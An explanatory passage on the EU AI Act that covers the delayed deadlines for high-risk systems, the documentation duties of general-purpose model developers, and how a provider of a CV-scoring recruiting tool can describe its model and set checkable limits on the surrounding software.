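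These rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards they need before they have to comply. The recruiting tool is a stand-alone system, and the Act lists the uses of such systems in Annex III. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the December 2027 date for that list.

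Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had a separate duty to document a model's architecture and size, how they trained and tested it, what the training was meant to optimise, and what data and computing power they used. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Most free and open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

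A provider can meet the requirement to describe a model's "general logic" by explaining its architecture and training goal, but this doesn't explain why the model gave one applicant a 7 and another a 4. The provider can be much more exact about the surrounding software. It could state that the model receives one CV at a time, has no tools and can return only a whole number from 1 to 10, and an inspector could check each of these limits in ordinary code.
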